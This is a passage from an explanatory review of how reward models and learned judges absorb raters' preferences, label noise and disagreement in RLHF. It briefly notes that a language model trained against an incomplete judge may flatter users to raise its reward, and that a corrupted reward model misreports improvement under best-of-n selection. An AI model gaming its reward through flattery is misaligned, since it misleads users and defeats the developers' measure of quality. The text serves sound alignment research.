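Harmless tastes are subject to the same restriction. Suppose one rater adds 2 points for flattery and another adds 2 points for dry humor, and that neither quality affects the ten rubric scores. A developer fits a separate judge to each rater:

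| What the judge can use | First rater's judge: points for flattery | Second rater's judge: points for humor |
|---|---|---|
| The full text, with unlimited data | +2 | +2 |
| The ten rubric scores | 0 | 0 |
| The ten scores and a humor score | 0 | +2 |
| The ten scores, a humor score and a flattery score | +2 | +2 |
| The same twelve scores, with no positive weight allowed on flattery | 0 | +2 |

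The ten rubric scores exclude the preference for flattery, but also the preference for humor. Only the third and fifth judges exclude flattery and keep humor, and to build either one, the developer has to know that humor matters to some raters and that it is harmless.

The developer can't tell from the judge's fit which kind of preference it has lost. In the earlier worked example, missing a rater's individual taste lowered R² from 0.70 to 0.55. If the same numbers hold for both of these raters, and the ten rubrics capture everything except their individual tastes, both judges' R² falls by the same amount, although one has lost a taste for flattery and the other a taste for humor. In the admissions study, true scores were available to check this, but for AI answers someone has to look at what the judge no longer rewards and decide whether it should be rewarded.

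Adding criteria lets a judge recover more of a rater's preferences, but it also makes unwanted preferences more likely to leak in, since almost any property of an answer can be inferred from a long enough list of scores. It also requires more data, because a few dozen choices from one rater might be enough to estimate ten weights roughly, but not 89.

Leaving flattery out of the criteria also means the judge can't penalise it. The second judge in the table gives no weight to flattery itself, much as the persona study's aggregator gave none to harmlessness. If a developer trains a language model against this judge, flattery won't directly lower the model's reward, and the model may flatter users whenever this happens to raise one of the ten scores. *From Constitutions to Control* mentions this risk for any behavior that its criteria omit. Its experiments couldn't test the risk properly, because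 they chose among fixed sets of answers and never let the language model search for new ways to raise its reward.

Isley and colleagues also acknowledge that biased labels can distort the weights even on legitimate criteria. If women do more public service and the labels are biased against women, a model may learn to put too little weight on public service. Swapping male and female names would not detect this, because the model treats both versions of an application the same.

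### Showing raters what the judge has inferred

Raters could help decide which preferences a judge should keep. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested a way to do this with about 450 people who chose between responses to moral dilemmas and about 450 who chose between films. For each domain, a language model wrote reasons for choosing various options and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and humor for the films. Their program found a direction in an embedding for each dimension, then fitted ten weights to each person's 20 choices.

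A third of the participants in each study only made choices. For the others, the program also showed three inferences about each choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity". Half of these people could confirm or remove each inference, and the other half could change its strength on a five-level scale. The program then pulled the fitted weights towards the corrected values. The gains in accuracy on choices left out of the fit, in percentage points, were:

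| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding confirmed or removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding inferences with corrected strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions predicted choices at least as well as the ten unnamed dimensions that capture the most variation among the options. This is a stronger test than comparing them with random dimensions, which are easy to beat. In these two domains, then, restricting the judge to dimensions that people can read did not make its predictions less accurate than those from an unnamed set of the same size. The corrections helped most when a person had made few choices.

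The same approach would be harder to apply to AI answers, which Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed without testing people. Their fifteen dimensions for answers include conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but not flattery, humor or accuracy. Together they captured about 6% of the variation among answers, compared with 15–17% in the other domains. Much of the remaining variation is probably subject matter, about which a rater may have no preference, so the 6% doesn't measure how much of people's tastes the dimensions capture. But the best fifteen unnamed dimensions would have captured about seven times as much variation. The named dimensions also overlapped heavily. On average, the other fourteen could predict about 46% of the variation along any one of them, so a preference blocked on one dimension could still influence the judge through the others.

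It's also unclear whether people would use such corrections to remove preferences they disapprove of. In all four groups that could correct inferences, people preferred the profile that included their corrections to one based on their choices alone, even in the film group whose corrections had not improved accuracy. They may have recognised their own edits, or described the tastes they would like to have. For example, someone who always picks action films might sincerely remove "You love action intensity".

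The judge's accuracy doesn't show whether an edit of this kind was mistaken or considered, because accuracy measures how well the judge predicts what people later choose. If a rater removes the inference that they like flattery but keeps choosing flattering answers, the edited judge will be less accurate but closer to what the rater wants. Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of edit by asking people why they removed each inference, then having them compare answers picked by the edited and unedited judges some days later.

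A rater's edits also can't deal with preferences that the rater approves of but other people object to. A rater who enjoys flattery has no reason to remove that preference, and one who doesn't notice a stereotype won't correct it. The developer would also have to check the profile, and the people described by any stereotypes would have to check it for those.

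## Judges trained on several people's scores

A developer can also train the judge on several raters' judgments, hoping that the others will outvote any one rater's unwanted preferences. Faustino's third question was whether one bad rater could spoil such a judge. The answer depends on how the developer collects and combines the judgments. The developer can assign each answer to one randomly chosen rater for scoring, average all the raters' scores for each answer, or have raters choose between pairs of answers and pool their choices.

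### Random raters and averaged scores

A judge that minimises squared error learns to predict the mean score that similar answers receive. That mean is the average of the raters' individual standards, whether a random rater scores each answer or the developer averages all the raters' scores beforehand. With enough data, both methods therefore produce the same judge.

The reported fit is very different, however. In the earlier worked example, a judge that captures only the shared preference has an R² of 0.55, whether the scores come from one rater or from random raters. Averaging the scores of fourteen independent raters shrinks the other 0.45 of the variance to 0.032, so the same judge's R² rises to 0.55/0.582, or 0.94, although it still explains only 0.55 of the variance in any one rater's scores. Sprejer and colleagues' better fit to the average of their fourteen personas than to random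 ones was therefore no evidence that the aggregator had recovered any of them.

Averaging several people's scores doesn't reduce the number of ratings a developer needs. With 1,600 ratings, a developer can get one score for each of 1,600 answers or fourteen scores for each of 114. Averaging fourteen scores divides the noise variance by fourteen but leaves only a fourteenth as many answers, so the judge's slopes are about equally precise either way. Collecting several scores per answer shows how much the raters disagree, but it covers fewer kinds of answer.

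### One bad rater among fourteen

Suppose that thirteen raters add 1 point to an answer's score for each extra point of clarity, and a fourteenth subtracts 1. A judge trained on all their scores with squared error learns a slope of (13 − 1)/14, or about 0.86. It rewards clarity slightly less than the thirteen raters do but still ranks clear answers above unclear ones. If a share f of the raters subtract the point instead of adding it, the slope is 1 − 2f, which is zero when f is one half.

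One rater in fourteen who rewards flattery has little effect on the judge if the other thirteen penalize it. If the thirteen are indifferent to flattery and the fourteenth adds 2 points for it, a judge trained on the average score adds 2/14, or about 0.14 points. This effect is small, but no other rater offsets it, so the judge will prefer the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers.

*BA-DPO* (2026) proves a similar result for training on choices. The learned reward can absorb the raters' average bias, but not each rater's deviation from it, because the model's input does not identify the rater.

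A rater can have much more influence on one topic than overall. Suppose the bad rater supplies 7% of all the scores but 80% of those on medical questions. A reward model takes the text as input, so it can learn a different slope for clarity on medical questions. That slope will be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6, and the model will score unclear medical answers higher. *CleanRM* (2026) describes the same failure in general terms: where the labels are very often wrong, ordinary training makes the reward model memorise the corrupted feedback. If medical questions are only a small part of the data, the failure will barely affect overall accuracy.

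An aggregator isn't given the topic, but something similar can happen if one rater scores the unusual answers. In a straight-line fit, an answer's influence on the slope grows with the square of its distance from the average. Suppose 1,568 of 1,600 answers have harmlessness scores that vary by about 0.3 points, and the other 32 score 3 points lower. Those 32 answers account for about two thirds of the weight in the harmlessness slope. If one rater with a slope of −1 scores all 32, the fitted slope is about −0.3, even though the other thirteen raters have slopes of +1 and gave 93% of the scores. Assigning raters to answers at random, as in the persona study, largely prevents this.

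### Medians and robust losses

A judge that minimises absolute error rather than squared error learns the median score instead of the mean. If thirteen raters give an answer 7 and one gives it 1, the mean is 6.6 and the median is 7. A common compromise, the Huber loss, squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of any single score. Sprejer and colleagues did not try losses of this kind.

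If one of fourteen raters adds 2 points for flattery and all of them score without noise, the median doesn't change. If their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the bonus raises the median by 0.09 points and the mean by 0.14, because many of that rater's scores fall within the ordinary variation. The median also reduces the influence of uncommon preferences, whether or not they are unwanted. Without noise, a liking for dry humor shared by six of the fourteen raters would not affect it.

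Another approach fits a separate judge to each rater and takes the median of each weight across the judges. If thirteen raters' judges have a slope of +1 and the fourteenth's has a slope of −1, the median is +1, however many answers the fourteenth rater scored. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a version of this to limit what raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. It also proves that, with k raters, entirely removing the incentive to misreport can reduce their total satisfaction to 1/k of the best achievable. The approach requires enough scores from each rater to fit a judge, and getting them is often the hardest part.

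For choices between two answers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for labels that are reversed at random with a known probability ε:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded choice − ε × loss on the reversed choice] / (1 − 2ε)

When the error rate ε is 10%, the recorded choice gets a weight of 1.125 and the reversed one a weight of −0.125, which cancels the average effect of the wrong labels. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information. The developer has to estimate the error rates, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods relying on such estimates can be brittle. The formula also doesn't suit a rater who likes flattery, since that rater's choices are wrong only on pairs where flattery matters.

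Developers can instead give less weight to raters who seem unreliable. Some models include a number for each rater that measures how closely their choices follow the common reward, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the correct labels and each rater's reliability together, then adjusts training accordingly. This method needs a record of who made each choice, and its gains should be less precise on a dataset without one, according to the paper.

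It's hard to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. If a method measures reliability by agreement with other raters, a careful person with unusual tastes will look unreliable. Having raters repeat some judgments would distinguish these people from inconsistent raters.

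### Experiments with careless raters

Wu measured how much damage wrong labels do by reversing a growing share of the choices in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset at random and training reward models on the results. For the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, the curve was roughly as follows:

| Labels reversed | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|
| 10% | Accuracy falls by 0.9 points, and the preferred answer changes on 11% of pairs |
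| 16% | The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halves |
| 30% | Accuracy is still above 61% |
| 50% | Accuracy is at chance, and the preferred answer changes on 44% of pairs |

For a model with 2 billion parameters, the reward gap halved at 33% label noise. As with tired raters, noisier labels should shrink even a perfect reward model's gaps without changing its ranking. For example, if raters prefer one answer 90% of the time, reversing 16% of the labels cuts the gap from 2.2 to 1.2. Wu, however, treats the shrinking gap as damage that accuracy does not show.

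Label errors did more damage on close calls, where real raters are likely to make most of their mistakes. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps changed the preferred answer on 40% of pairs, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed it on only 23%. The model's scores also depended more on length as the labels got worse, with a correlation of 0.16 on clean labels and 0.39 when half were reversed. A judge trained on careless raters' labels may therefore prefer longer answers even if none of the raters does.

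Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With 50% of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random according to the model trained on clean labels. But the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the picks were improving.

Reversing labels at random simulates careless raters rather than raters with bad taste. The same is true of most of the distortions that Sprejer and colleagues applied to their personas, which changed how the personas used the rating scale. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) includes a test meant to represent raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, but it moves each affected label up or down at random, so it mostly adds noise. The closest evidence on biased raters comes from the earlier experiment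 with job recommendations, where ordinary reward models led to more stereotyped recommendations as the share of stereotyped labels rose. Researchers don't seem to have published results showing how a learned judge changes as a growing share of its raters prefers flattery.

### Pooled choices and hidden context

Training a judge on several raters' pooled choices does not produce the same judge as training it on their average scores, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a random rater prefers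 an answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the model's rewards rank answers by their observed average win rates, which are their Borda counts. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the observed one, since otherwise raising or lowering that answer's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the rewards put the answers in the same order as the observed rates. The proof assumes that the model can give every answer its own reward.

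Suppose that 60% of raters mildly prefer answer A, scoring it 6 and B 5, while 40% strongly prefer B, scoring it 9 and A 2. The average score is 4.4 for A and 6.6 for B, so a judge trained on scores ranks B higher. If raters always choose the answer they like better, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a judge trained on choices rates A higher by 0.41 (the natural log of 60/40).

In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users' choices. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, American aid for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them. If users had scored responses instead of choosing between them, the minority's strong preference would have had more weight.

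That isn't always an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Suppose some of the fourteen raters add 2 points for flattery and the rest subtract half a point:

| Raters who like flattery | Points for flattery, trained on scores | Reward for flattery, trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 14 | −0.32 | −2.56 |
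| 3 of 14 | +0.04 | −1.30 |
| 5 of 14 | +0.39 | −0.59 |
| 7 of 14 | +0.75 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows the reward gap between a flattering answer and an otherwise identical plain one, assuming raters always choose the answer they like better. Three raters who like flattery are enough to make the judge trained on scores favor it, while the judge trained on choices would favor it only if a majority did. Training on scores protects a minority with a strong need, but for the same reason it also amplifies strong bad taste when only a few raters have it.

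### What else affects the ranking

Raters' inconsistency can make their choices more informative, because choices that never vary don't show how strongly a rater prefers one output. If the raters in the example instead choose according to the Bradley–Terry rule, the 60% who prefer A by 1 point pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B by 7 points almost always pick B. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, so the judge ranks B higher, as it would if trained on scores.

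The ranking also depends on which other answers the raters compare. Go back to raters who always pick their favorite, and add answer C, a near-copy of B that everybody likes slightly less. A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons. B beats A in 40% and C in all of them, so its average is 70%, and it overtakes A:

| How the developer combines the judgments | Best of A and B | Best of A, B and C |
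|---|---|---|
| Average of numerical scores | B | B |
| Pooled choices | A | B |
| Majority vote on each pair, then training | A | A |

Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies, so this could easily happen in practice. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but the developer must decide how to measure closeness. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, that stops C from changing the result but discards the size of every majority.

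Borda count rewards broad acceptability, so critics say it favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model, which has to score all answers with one limited formula, can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average satisfaction can be lost by learning from choices. They measure each rater's satisfaction with an answer from 0 to 1 and assume that raters choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, with a number β for how reliably they pick the better answer. Distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that the method achieves. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

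(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5, raters pick an answer that is 0.2 better 73% of the time, and the formula gives a distortion of 2.5, so in the worst case no method achieves more than about 40% of the best average. Borda count can do worse, but *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that Borda's distortion is at most twice the formula's value in a closely related model where raters rank all the answers.

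Gölz and colleagues show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average when raters choose between them. They also found that if the trained model has to stay close to the original one, as developers usually require, ordinary RLHF can do exponentially worse as β grows. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the original model writes. Without the mismatch, RLHF is optimal up to a constant factor. This is a good reason to collect comparisons on the original model's answers, although even an optimal method can lose a lot in the worst case.

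Asking each rater for more than one comparison would help with some of this. Single comparisons produce a 50–50 result both when everyone is indifferent and when the population is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. If raters judge the same pair twice, indifferent people will repeat their choice half the time, while people with strong preferences will nearly always repeat theirs. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. To use this method, the developer has to record which choices came from the same person.

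### Modelling the spread of scores

Where such records don't exist, the reward model can still estimate how much raters disagree about an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose doing this with distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts choices with

P(rater chooses A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

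where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model has to infer the spread from how an answer does against many others. An answer that everyone finds average will beat nearly every weak answer and lose to nearly every strong one. A divisive answer wins some comparisons and loses others against both.

They tested this on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, where some labels record which answer was more helpful and others which was more harmless. The model wasn't told which labels were which. It attributed 0.89 of the variation in reward to the answers themselves, rather than to hidden context, when trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 when trained on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 when trained on both. The lower share for the combined labels reflected their mix of two standards.

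A developer can use the spread in an answer's estimated reward to be cautious, by ranking answers on a low percentile instead of the mean. On jailbreak prompts, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking by the 1st percentile from a second version of the method reduced this to 13%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the mean from that same version raised the harmful answer's rate to 32%, so the improvement came from using the low percentile.

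This caution could limit an unwanted preference that only a few raters have, because the other raters' scores keep the low percentile down. But it applies to every kind of disagreement. Suppose a plain answer has a mean score of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and a funny one has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. Their 1st percentiles are 4.7 and 1.0, so the judge scores the plain answer much higher even though raters on average like the funny one more. The method also doesn't adapt to individual users, as Lee and colleagues note. It estimates how much people disagree about humor but not which of them enjoy it.

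### Separate judges for groups

If raters fall into groups with different tastes, a developer can train a judge for each group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. From 971 comparisons, a single reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly. When they first sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a model for each, accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

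The size of this gain isn't very informative, because the single model did worse than chance and the groups had conflicting tastes by design. The paper also doesn't specify which choices were used to assign held-out raters to clusters. If they were the same choices the method was then tested on, the result is too optimistic.

Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a reward model for each group and then tunes one language model to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that with this method, the minority's scores got worse as its share of the data fell. This is probably because a small group supplies too few choices to train its own reward model well.

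Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give the strongest guarantees, in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method handles overlapping groups, such as parents and people over 60. It keeps a mixture of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixtures for all their groups. Each comparison updates every group the rater is in. With enough comparisons, the method achieves the optimal distortion bound from Gölz and colleagues for every group at once. If the members of a group agree on a favorite answer that the system may freely serve, the group's distortion approaches 1.

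Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, turning each person's ratings into a single choice for training. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as sixteen personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group, so 1.28 means that this group's ratings would be 28% higher under its own best fixed mixture:

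| Method | Coffee, human ratings | Answers, simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Brodkey and colleagues, with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for everyone together | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the human ratings, training for everyone together left the worst-off group worse off than no training did. Using groups fixed this, but did only slightly better than serving coffees at random. The gain over random was much larger for the simulated ratings, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

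The developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Adding more groups in itself requires few extra comparisons, but the number needed is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. To get the same guarantee for a group that makes up 5% of users as for the whole population, the developer needs about 20 times as many comparisons. Groups are also useful only if their members' tastes differ from other people's. Eldagla and colleagues found a single shared direction in real choices, which suggests that these differences may often be small for AI answers.

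Separating raters also means that other people's scores no longer dilute one rater's bias. The rater whose liking for flattery added 0.14 points to the scores of a judge trained on fourteen people would add the full 2 points to a judge trained on that rater alone, and half a point to a judge trained on a group of four if the other three were indifferent to flattery. None of these methods can distinguish a group whose needs the majority overlooks from one whose tastes the developer has good reason to exclude.
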